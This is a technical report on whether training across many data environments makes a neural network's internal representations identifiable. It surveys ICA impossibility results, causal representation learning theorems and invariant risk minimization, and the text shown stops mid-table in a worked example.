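# Does training across many environments fix what a model's internal representations mean?

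## The question, the argument and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a trained neural network computes internally for a given input. A network that classifies photographs turns each picture into hundreds or thousands of activations, and its later layers use only those activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation more formally as a function f that assigns a feature vector to every input in some domain.

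Representations matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because they are the natural place to look for a model's concepts. A developer who wants to monitor a model for deception, or make it more honest by editing its activations, has to assume that some internal quantity stands for deception or honesty and will still do so on untested inputs. That assumption is shaky if training leaves the representation largely arbitrary, and many different representations can fit the same data equally well. Training on enough different sources, conditions and tasks might solve this problem by leaving so few representations that fit them all that a model's concepts become nearly unique. Whether that is true, and whether it would help alignment, depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

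### Why a network's internal coordinates are free

Splitting a network at some layer gives two parts. The first computes the representation f(x), and the second, g, turns it into the output g(f(x)). If we add any invertible map h to the end of the first part and its inverse to the start of the second, the representation becomes h(f(x)), but the inverse undoes the change, so the output is the same for every input.

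If the second half of the model is linear, its weights can easily be adjusted to compensate for a change in the activations. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and the next layer weights them by 2 and 5, which gives 11. If we replace the activations with their sum and difference, (4, 2), and the weights with 3.5 and −1.5, the result is 14 − 3, again 11. The same can be done for any invertible matrix applied to the activations. A nonlinear h is harder to compensate for, because the later layers must be able to compute its inverse. A particular architecture may therefore permit far fewer changes than the general argument suggests, though reordering the neurons in a layer is nearly always possible.

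The two networks give the same output for every possible input, including inputs from sources that neither has seen, so more data or more varied data cannot distinguish them. Variety could settle the coordinates only if combined with a restriction on what the later layers can compute, on which solutions training tends to reach, or on how the world produced the data.

### Identifiability, and three things "fixed meaning" can stand for

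In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable when two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of observations, so it lacks this kind of freedom. A biased coin is identifiable because its only parameter is the probability of heads, which unlimited tosses would reveal. Their counterexample is a coin simulated by a computer, which draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 per cent of the time, as does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of tosses can distinguish these two settings, and a better algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the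 model, not of the method used to estimate it.

Strict uniqueness is too much to expect of a representation, so theorems usually guarantee uniqueness only up to a stated set of changes, called the remaining ambiguity. If two representations can differ by any invertible linear map, a linear classifier that works on one has a counterpart on the other, but distances and angles need not be preserved. If they can differ only by rotations and reflections, distances are preserved but individual coordinates are not. If they can differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates, each coordinate keeps its content. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, regard this last ambiguity as generally impossible to remove, because there is no reason for an object's horizontal position to run from left to right rather than right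 to left.

Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs reach the same representation, up to the remaining ambiguity. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generated the data, up to the remaining ambiguity. Alignment also needs a third property, which this report calls human-concept match. An internal concept has this property if it applies to the same cases as the corresponding human concept, including cases absent from training.

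A recording of two people talking shows the difference between statistical and structural identifiability. Call their voices a and b, and suppose they are independent and equally loud. One microphone picks up a at full strength and b at half strength, and the other does the reverse. Principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variation, returns the sum a + b and the difference a − b in every run, apart from sign and scale. These outputs are statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, since neither is a voice. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals, returns a and b here.

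If a radio replaces the person in the first speaker's chair, the method still recovers the sound from that chair correctly. The recovered signal still matches a cause of the data, so structural identifiability holds. Human-concept match fails, because anyone who used the signal to mean "a person is speaking" would now be wrong. They could not have detected this problem from the original recording, where every sound from the chair came from a person.

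Nelson and colleagues prove that structural identifiability is strictly stronger than statistical identifiability. This makes sense, because runs that all match the same causes must match one another. Human-concept match falls outside this ordering. The useless-looking sum and difference are enough to tell whether the room is silent, so a representation can carry a human concept faithfully while getting the causes wrong.

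The confusion between the two older senses is partly historical. According to Nelson and colleagues, the statistical notion comes from mathematical statistics and the structural one from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. That question presupposes that the true structure is among the candidates. In linear ICA the two notions nearly always hold together, because data from some other process may have no decomposition into independent parts at all, and the literature came to use the terms interchangeably. In ordinary regression, one can hold without the other. With unlimited data, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship determines the slope exactly, even though no straight line describes the relationship.

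### The argument in five premises

The case for variety speaks of environments. An environment is a source or condition of data with its own probability distribution, which shares some mechanisms with the others. In the version that Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, study, one unknown mixing function turns latent variables into observations everywhere, while the mechanisms behind the latent variables change from one environment to the next. The environments might be patients in a medical study or countries in an international survey. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

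1. A broad corpus supplies many environments that differ in useful ways.
2. Fitting them all leaves fewer possible representations.
3. What remains is shared by all good models and matches the causes of the data.
4. It includes the human concepts that alignment needs.
5. A concept fixed in this way is easier to find in a model, easier to specify, and easier to make govern the model's behaviour.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Huh and colleagues give the best-known statement of premise 2, the multitask scaling hypothesis. The idea is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions. They go on to premise 3 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they name model size and the diversity of data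 and tasks as drivers of this convergence. They also note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so the representations of models trained on different senses may never fully match.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves a result for a narrower setting, in which agents gather noisy evidence before deciding. Neuroscientists use this family of tasks widely. Any agent that solves enough of these tasks optimally must form a disentangled representation, one that keeps the underlying factors apart. Task diversity again drives the result, provided the tasks together span the space of the underlying variables. This supports premises 2 and 3 in that setting. It also makes premise 1 more demanding than it looks, since a large number of tasks that all probe the same few variables would not be enough.

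*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which seven geometric tasks generate training data from the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Models that learned different single tasks arranged the cities in clearly different ways. Models that learned several tasks at once arrived at similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common. These results are what premise 2 predicts, although this world has only a pair of coordinates to find. However, when the experimenters took models pretrained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned them to add new cities, some tasks prevented those cities from fitting into the existing arrangement. Later training therefore did not reliably build on the common representation that broad training had produced.

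Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, look to identifiability theory for answers to questions that the Platonic hypothesis leaves open, such as which restrictions on a model make convergence possible. The main defender of premise 4 is the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, he has argued that the physical world can be summarised compactly, that a wide variety of minds and machines will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. People in the same community express premise 5 as a hope that, if a capable model forms a concept of human values simply by modelling people well, much of alignment might reduce to finding and using that concept.

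Premise 2 narrows the possible representations, because a representation must keep more information to serve more tasks. But a task constrains the front half of a network only through the back half, and a flexible back half can use that information in any coordinates. The claim that broad training fixes which concepts a model has, and not just how much information it retains, needs one of the further restrictions already mentioned. Premise 3 has a similar gap. Models trained on much the same human-made data may agree because their data are similar, whatever the causes behind the data were.

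### What a single source of data leaves open

The classical results concern the least varied case, a single source of unlabeled data, and they are mostly negative. Two independent latent variables that each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1 form a round cloud on a scatter plot. If the axes are rotated by any angle, the new coordinates are again independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, states the general fact that if Z is a standard Gaussian vector, then QZ has the same distribution as Z for every rotation or reflection Q. Someone who observes a linear mixture of such variables therefore cannot learn which axes were original.

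Counting helps explain why. Variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Ten variables have 55 of these, but the mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries.

In the linear case, this problem arises only with Gaussian variables. If the two latent variables are uniform instead, the cloud of points is a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is near its maximum, the other must be near zero. Requiring independence therefore identifies the original axes. When the sources are non-Gaussian and the mixing matrix loses no information, linear ICA recovers the sources up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift. Darmois and Skitovich proved the essential result in the 1950s, and it allows ICA to separate two voices recorded by two microphones.

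Neural networks are nonlinear, and so is the process that turns objects and lighting into pixels. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the original factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 by slightly generalising a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. Height and weight, for example, are correlated. Suppose we keep height but replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the weight. Height and this percentile therefore meet every requirement for being the independent factors behind the data, but so do weight and the percentile of height among people of equal weight.

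Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call the outcome absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as a component. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that one can transform the data arbitrarily before applying the percentile trick, so practically any function of the observations can serve as a "factor". Knowing the distributions of the true factors doesn't help, because each coordinate can be stretched separately to match any distribution. In an annotated list of *Publications*, Hyvärinen summarizes the 1999 paper as showing that the solution is highly non-unique when the data have no structure in time, and as proposing a strong restriction on the nonlinearity to address this. The paper allowed only maps that preserve angles, and even then, with two sources, a rotation remained undetermined.

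Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the point home to deep learning. Their theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. For every such set there are infinitely many others with exactly the same distribution, in which each new variable depends on all of the old ones. The proof carries the Gaussian rotation over to every other distribution:

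1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which makes all of them uniform.
2. Convert the percentiles to standard Gaussian values.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries, so that everything mixes with everything.
4. Convert back to percentiles, then to the original distributions.

Suppose two latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and both equal 0.5. Converted to Gaussian values, they are (0, 0), which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the alternative variables also both equal 0.5. If only the first original variable rises to 0.84, its Gaussian value becomes 1, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair into (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives 0.76 for both alternative variables. The same change therefore affects one cause in the original description but two in the alternative. A generator that takes the alternative variables, undoes the transformation and then runs as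 before will produce the same images with the same probabilities as the original. A method given only the images must therefore be wrong about the underlying variables in at least one of the two cases.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image data sets, with fifty random seeds for every setting. Seeds and tuning choices seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. The freedom in the theorem therefore had visible effects in practice, although these were small networks trained on mostly artificial images, with objectives quite unlike those of a modern language model.

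The theorem is about arbitrary data sets, and actual data need not be arbitrary. The group's follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), allows that some model may naturally settle on the true factors because real generating processes have structure that favours them. But the theorem rules out finding those factors from the observations alone. The method must prefer some solutions to others, and that preference must match the process that generated the data. Allowing causes to influence one another does not remove the difficulty, since, as Ng and colleagues observe, independent latent variables are the easier special case of the causal problem.

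### What a second environment adds

Both impossibility proofs assume that every observation is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. In the earlier example, the two Gaussian variables with variance 1 look the same after any rotation. A second environment could have the same mixing function and still have independent latent variables, but with variances of 4 and 1.

After the same 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. Both have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. These coordinates looked independent in the first environment but are dependent in the second, which rules out the rotation. For a general angle θ, the covariance is 1.5 × sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. The second environment therefore rules out every rotation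 except those, which only swap the variables or flip their signs.

Suppose instead that both variances had risen to 4. The cloud would be larger but still round, so the covariance would be zero at every angle and no rotation would be ruled out. Adding a third environment with both variances at 9, or a thousand more like it, would not help, because what matters is how the environments differ, not how many there are. With finite data, the size of the difference matters too. If the variances are 1.1 and 1, the 45-degree rotation produces a correlation of about 0.05. That rules the rotation out in principle, but it would take roughly two thousand samples to distinguish the correlation from zero with any confidence.

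The example also illustrates the difficulty with premise 2, since the second environment does not by itself settle which axes are the true ones. Data with variances 4 and 1 on the original axes are the same data as two variables with variance 2.5 and correlation 0.6 on the rotated axes. The calculation selected the original axes because it assumed that the true latent variables stay independent in every environment. If the rotated pair were the real causes and one had begun to influence the other, the same reasoning would always choose the wrong axes. A network not required to keep its coordinates independent could fit both environments with either pair.

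The requirement is stricter for curved mixing functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the gain from extra environments by counting constraints. The latent variables must be independent within each environment, so each environment with a different distribution adds conditions that a false solution could violate. In their proof sketch, they choose a reference environment and build a matrix of how far each variable's distribution parameter departs from its reference value in every other environment. The matrix must have full rank, meaning that the environments together shift the parameters in as many linearly independent directions as there are variables. For Gaussian variables the parameter is −1/(2 × variance). Starting from variances (1, 1), the environments (4, 1) and (1, 4) give departures of (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8), which meet the condition. The environments (4, 4) and (9, 9) give (3/8,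 3/8) and (4/9, 4/9), which point the same way. So do the departures for (4, 1) and (9, 1), where the second variable never changes. In either case the proof guarantees nothing, however many more environments of the same kind one collects.

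## How changes between environments identify hidden causes

The full-rank condition is part of a general theorem about curved mixing functions in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019). The theorem assumes that every observation is labelled with its environment, such as a time segment, a class or an experimental condition. Within each environment, the latent variables must be independent, and each must follow a distribution with k parameters that can change between environments, such as the mean and variance of a Gaussian (k = 2). The mixing function can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must be the same in every environment and never map two latent states to the same observation. For d latent variables, the theorem needs dk + 1 environments that satisfy the full-rank condition. Ten Gaussian variables therefore need 11 environments if only their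 variances change, and 21 if their means change too.

### Why the environment label helps

The proof compares the density of one observation x across environments. In each environment, this density equals the density of the latent state behind x, multiplied by a factor for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space there. Because all environments share the mixing function, the factor cancels when we divide the density of x in one environment by its density in another. The resulting ratio depends only on the latent variables.

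For example, two Gaussian variables z₁ and z₂ with mean zero might have variances (1, 1) in a reference environment and (4, 1) in a second one. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the reference density is (3/8)z₁² − log 2, so anyone who knew the variances could calculate z₁² from the observed densities without knowing the mixing function. A third environment with variances (1, 4) would give z₂² in the same way.

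A learner that isn't given the variances might find a different pair of variables, w₁ and w₂, that are also independent Gaussians with mean zero in every environment. To fit the data, this pair must reproduce the same density ratios, so z₁² = a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c for some constants a, b and c. If a and b were both nonzero, z₁ would be a mixture of w₁ and w₂, and the right-hand side would have zero slope only at w₁ = w₂ = 0. But z₁² is at its minimum, and so has zero slope, along the whole curve of latent states where z₁ = 0. One of a and b must therefore be zero, and z₁ depends on only one of w₁ and w₂.

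This last step fails when only the means change. The log ratios are then linear in z₁ and z₂ instead of quadratic, so they have no turning point. Khemakhem and colleagues show that for Gaussian variables with constant variances, the latent variables can be determined only up to a rotation, however many environments there are. In most other cases, the theorem recovers the latent variables except for their order and a separate stretching of each one's scale.

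Varying a single parameter between environments can be enough to identify the hidden causes. In one of the paper's examples, a parameter u sets the variances of two variables to u and u². Three environments, with u equal to 1, 2 and 3, are enough because the two variances change at different rates.

### When hidden variables cause one another

The theorem still assumes that the causes are independent within each environment, but the causes behind real data are often related. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) give the example of sinks and mirrors, which tend to appear in the same pictures. They propose treating variables as separate if one could intervene on each without intervening on the others.

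A causal graph describes such relations with arrows from each latent variable to those it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its direct effects are its children. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own independent noise, and the shared mixing function then turns the latent variables into observations. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents, while a soft one changes how it depends on them without removing the connection. For example, randomly assigning patients to a drug is a hard intervention on who takes it, and raising its price is a soft one.

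Methods that look for independent variables fail when one hidden variable causes another. Suppose z₂ = 0.5·z₁ + noise, and the environments differ only in the variances of z₁ and the noise. Then z₁ and the noise are independent in every environment, so nonlinear ICA returns them instead of z₁ and z₂. Recovering z₂ requires a different assumption, and most of the theorems assume that each environment changes only one variable's mechanism.

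Squires and colleagues prove that when the causal relations and the mixing function are both linear, a baseline environment plus one hard intervention on each latent variable determines the graph and the variables, up to order and scale. Their method starts from the inverse of the observations' covariance matrix. This matrix is a sum with one term per latent variable, and an intervention changes only its target's term, so subtracting the baseline matrix isolates that change. The difference involves one direction in the data if the target has no parents, and two if it does. When there is only one, it shows how to compute the target variable from the observations. The method finds the parentless variables first, removes their directions and continues down the graph.

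One intervention per variable is also necessary in the worst case. In the example above, an intervention on z₁ alone would leave the weight of 0.5 unchanged. A model whose two variables are z₁ and the noise, with no arrow between them, would fit both environments perfectly.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) does not assume linearity. With two latent variables, a baseline and one hard intervention on each are enough to recover the graph and the variables, up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each, provided the original and altered mechanisms do not match in a finely tuned way. With more than two variables, the theorem uses two different hard interventions on each to recover the same information.

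Pairs are used because they again make terms cancel. Two environments with hard interventions on the same variable share the mechanisms of all other variables, so the ratio of their densities depends only on the intervened variable. If one intervention makes it Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other shifts the mean to 1, the log ratio of the second density to the first at any observation equals the variable's value minus 0.5. With soft interventions, the ratio would also depend on the variable's parents.

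The learner must know which two environments form a pair, but need not know which variable they target. This requirement is stronger than it seems, because Ng and colleagues prove that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names. An experimenter who runs the same procedure at two strengths would have this knowledge, but someone who only collects data from different places usually would not.

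### What soft interventions leave open

Hard interventions are difficult to obtain. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) point out in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that nobody knows how to target an undiscovered variable, and that removing the influence of its causes may be impossible anyway. Ng and colleagues note that soft interventions, such as RNA interference, are common in genomics.

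Soft interventions leave an ambiguity, as a small example shows. Let z₂ = a·z₁ + noise, with a = 0.5 in one environment and a = 2 in another, and define w₂ = z₂ + z₁. Then w₂ = (a + 1)·z₁ + noise, so the pair (z₁, w₂) follows the same graph with the same noise, but with weights 1.5 and 3. The new mixing function subtracts z₁ from w₂ to recover z₂, then applies the old mixing function. Like the old one, it is the same in both environments. Every observation has the same probability as before, so the data cannot distinguish z₂ from w₂.

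More environments of this kind do not rule out the rival description, because each new weight a becomes a + 1 in it. The same problem arises with z₂ plus any other fixed multiple of z₁.

Suppose the environments are countries, and the latent variables behind a set of survey answers are schooling and income. If schooling affects income in every country, but differently in each, then income plus some multiple of schooling obeys all the same rules as income. Nothing in the training favors learning income over this combination, even though people have a word only for income.

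A hard intervention on z₂ sets a = 0. In the rival description the weight is then 1, so the arrow remains. Anyone who knows that the intervention cut the arrow can therefore reject w₂. This requires knowing the type of intervention as well as having the data. In an environment where a = −1, the rival's weight would be zero, and a researcher who mistook this soft change for a hard intervention would confidently recover w₂ instead of z₂.

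Whether the ambiguity arises depends on the rest of the graph. Suppose housing depends on income with weight b, and schooling has no direct effect on housing. If we replace income with income plus schooling, the equation for housing needs an extra term, −b times schooling, to cancel what we added. The rival model therefore needs a new arrow from schooling to housing, whose weight is exactly the negative of the weight on income in every environment. The theorems exclude such coincidences, so in this case income can't be mixed with schooling. If schooling does affect housing directly, the extra term only changes the weight of an existing arrow, and the ambiguity returns.

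In general, a variable can mix with any parent that is also a parent of all its children. Ng and colleagues call these its surrounding parents, and Jin and Syrgkanis credit the definition to a 2023 paper by Varıcı and colleagues on soft interventions. A variable with no children can mix with every parent, because the condition on children excludes none of them. In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, the first two variables are recoverable, but the third can mix with the second. If every variable directly affects all later ones, only the first is recoverable.

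Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this limit is unavoidable. For any linear model and any set of environments that satisfies their conditions, there is a rival model that also satisfies them and mixes every variable with all its surrounding parents. They prove the same for nonlinear models with groups of soft interventions on single variables. Soft interventions can come arbitrarily close to hard ones, but the theorem doesn't take this closeness into account, because it places no limit on how strong the remaining connection may be.

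### How many environments are enough

Environments outside the laboratory tend to change many things at once, which helps in Jin and Syrgkanis's approach. Their main theorem allows arbitrary changes to all the weights, and needs only d environments for d latent variables in the linear case. It recovers the graph exactly, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. A variable with three parents has three weights, and the theorem requires these to vary in enough directions, which takes at least four environments. An environment that changes all the weights provides a new set for every variable, while an intervention on one variable provides a new set only for that variable. The number of soft interventions on single variables needed in the worst case therefore grows with d², as does the number of possible arrows.

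Ng and colleagues extend this kind of result to nonlinear mixing functions. They assume that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, and first identify the variables that have no children. Such a variable appears only in its own Gaussian term of the joint log density, so they can recognise it by the constant curvature of the log density along it. Its neighbours in the recovered network of dependencies must be its parents. The procedure then repeats on the remaining variables.

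This requires more environments, at least 3d + 3E + T − 2S + 1, where d is the number of variables. E is the number of links in an undirected network that joins each variable to its parents, its children and its children's other parents, T is the number of triangles in that network, and S is the number of variables without children. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments and a chain of ten needs 56. If each of the ten variables affects all later ones, the number rises to 284.

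Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem requires linear relations and noise that is non-Gaussian in all but at most one variable. The theorem by Ng and colleagues requires Gaussian noise, and its conditions fail if the relations are linear in every environment. Someone with real data would have to know which of these assumptions hold before relying on either guarantee.

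The smallest counts come from intervening on several variables at once. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that with linear relations and linear mixing, the number of environments need only grow with the logarithm of d, even when the learner does not know which variables each environment intervenes on. For every two variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Five interventional environments are enough for ten variables, because there are ten ways to choose two environments out of five, so each variable can be intervened on in a different pair. Thirteen would be enough for a thousand variables.

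The interventions here are stronger than ordinary hard ones because they hold their targets at a constant value, which removes even the noise. A constant variable contributes no variation, so its direction disappears from the data. To find one variable's direction, the method finds what all the environments in which that variable is free have in common. Every other variable is constant in at least one of these environments, so only the desired direction remains. The method also needs two versions of the baseline, between which each variable's noise level changes by a different ratio.

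| Result | Causal relations | Mixing | Environments | Latent variables recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | none (independent) | general | dk + 1 | order and stretching, in most cases |
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | baseline and one hard intervention per variable | order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | general | general | known pair of hard interventions per variable | order and stretching |
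| Varıcı and colleagues | nonlinear | linear | soft interventions on single variables | surrounding parents |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | linear, non-Gaussian noise | linear | d, with arbitrary changes | surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | nonlinear, Gaussian noise | general | 3d + 3E + T − 2S + 1 | surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | linear | linear | about log d, each holding several variables constant | order and scale |

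All the results in the table that allow causal relations also recover the graph.

The counts don't specify how much data each environment must supply. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) criticizes Khemakhem and colleagues and the Hyvärinen and colleagues paper on auxiliary variables for giving guarantees only for unlimited data. Lee and colleagues do provide error bounds for their linear setting. The error in the estimated mixing matrix falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. According to them, the only earlier error bounds for this kind of problem fell with the fourth root, which would require sixteen times as much. Recovering the graph is harder, and their bound requires about four times the data to detect an arrow of given strength among twice as many latent variables.

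### Results on simulated and real data

The methods usually work on simulated data that satisfy their assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues used a neural network to mix five latent variables, with 1,000 samples from each of 40 environments. Their method's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true variables. An ordinary variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct data without using the environment label, failed to recover the variables, as did two variants designed for disentanglement.

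Jin and Syrgkanis tested their algorithm on random linear models with five, eight and ten latent variables. It recovered the whole causal graph in about 80 per cent of cases. The median error was below 1 per cent if mixing a variable with its surrounding parents counts as correct. Measured against the true variables, the errors were small for variables without surrounding parents but large for most of the others, and many estimates had almost nothing in common with the variable they were supposed to match. The theoretical ambiguity therefore appears in practice. The results also depended heavily on the cutoff below which a number was treated as zero.

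The tests with general mixing functions are smaller. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used two latent variables and fitted a separate model for every possible graph and assignment of targets, over 50 simulated processes. The correct model usually predicted held-out data best, and no other model recovered the latent variables. Ng and colleagues used three latent variables. The first two estimates closely matched the true variables, while the third also varied with its parent, as their theorem allows.

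The hidden variables behind real data are rarely known, so it is hard to check whether a method has recovered them. Khemakhem and colleagues estimated connections between regions from brain scans of the hippocampus, then compared these connections with known anatomy. Most were anatomically possible, and the two that were not could be indirect effects. This result is encouraging for the estimated connections, but it does not show that the method recovered the right hidden variables.

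Squires and colleagues analysed 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying 83 different mutations of one gene, treating each mutation as an intervention. Several mutations at sites known to drive cancer targeted latent variables with many effects in the estimated graph. Five latent variables were also associated with survival in a separate group of 589 patients, at a lenient significance level of 0.1. They call the output exploratory, and the sample size suggests why. The data set has about a thousand cells per mutation, whereas their simulations with parameters estimated from these data tested recovery on one million to 100 million samples.

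### What the guarantees rest on

All these theorems rely on a shared mixing function, because every cancellation described above depends on it. If the mixing function could change freely, each environment would be a separate single-source problem, and the impossibility results would apply to each one. Smaller changes can cause subtler errors. If the camera turns between two environments, independent variables with unequal variances can appear correlated in the second. A method that assumes a fixed camera would attribute the correlation to a causal link that does not exist.

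Some violations of the assumptions can be detected from the data. In the linear setting of Squires and colleagues, an intervention on a single variable can change the inverse covariance matrix in at most two directions. They propose a statistical test based on this limit, and it worked well in simulations. A change that affected many mechanisms, or the mixing function, would often fail the test. In the earlier example, no such test can distinguish a soft intervention from a hard one, because both descriptions predict exactly the same data.

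With linear mixing and no measurement noise, the number of latent variables can be found by counting the independent directions in which the observations vary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the number is known. For photographs or text, it is unclear whether a definite number exists, since one could describe a face with ten variables or a thousand.

Most of the theorems also require that the observations determine the latent variables, which is impossible if there are more latent variables than measurements. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one hard intervention per latent variable can still identify a linear model in that case if the noise is non-Gaussian, although covariances alone are no longer enough. But identifying the model does not let us recover the values of the latent variables from the measurements, because even with a known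 mixing matrix there are fewer equations than unknowns.

Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that identification is also possible with discrete data, but a theorem for continuous measurements does not automatically apply to words.

Finally, the guarantees apply to models that reproduce the distribution of every environment exactly. A model can do well on its training objective without coming close to this. One earlier method trains a network to recognise which environment an observation came from. In theory, the network must separate the latent variables to do this perfectly. But when Khemakhem and colleagues made one observed variable so different between environments that it was enough for the task, the network classified the observations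 accurately without separating the latent variables. Their own method, which models the full distribution of the data, did not fail in this way.

An exact fit to the data is also not enough to identify the hidden causes, because the theorems apply only to models that obey the assumed structure. The model's variables must be independent in each environment, or follow a causal graph that changes between environments only in the permitted ways. The methods above build these restrictions into the model, but ordinary training for accurate prediction does not.

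## Invariant risk minimization and what invariance selects

A developer who only wants to predict one quantity can also use environments to find the features that predict it in the same way everywhere, without recovering every hidden cause or modelling the rest of the data.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Its motivating example is a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert. The network can reach a low training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data, which does not discourage this shortcut.

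A second source of photographs can expose it. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the background matches the animal in 80 per cent of the pictures from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. A green background means an 80 per cent chance of a cow in the first country and 90 per cent in the second, so no single estimate based on the background is right in both. An estimate based on the animal's shape can be right in both, provided the shape is equally informative in each country. Mixing the two collections would hide this difference.

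### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen had already turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. The method relies on the fact that interventions elsewhere in a system don't change how the target's direct causes produce it, so predictions from those causes should have the same kind of errors in every environment. For each subset of the measured variables, it fits a separate regression in each environment, then looks for subsets whose errors have the same distribution across environments.

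Arjovsky and colleagues point out two obstacles to using this method in deep learning. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 variables already have more than a million subsets. The measured variables must also be plausible causes, which individual pixels are not.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation. The predictor consists of a representation Φ and a classifier w that acts on it, and Rᵉ stands for the average error in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimize

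Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.

The sum rewards accuracy. The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible for this representation in each environment separately, and a representation and classifier that together meet it are called an invariant predictor. With the usual measures of error, this means that the average target value for inputs with the same representation is the same in every environment where that representation occurs. The condition alone is not enough, because a representation that discards everything can also satisfy it.

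This is a two-level problem, since checking the condition for a single Φ requires another minimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical approximation, IRMv1, which minimizes

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary training error. The derivative in the second term measures how the error in environment e would change if we scaled all the predictions up slightly. If the derivative is zero, no small rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

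### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. There are two training environments, with σ² equal to 10 and 20, and the best linear predictions in each are:

| Inputs | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
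|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

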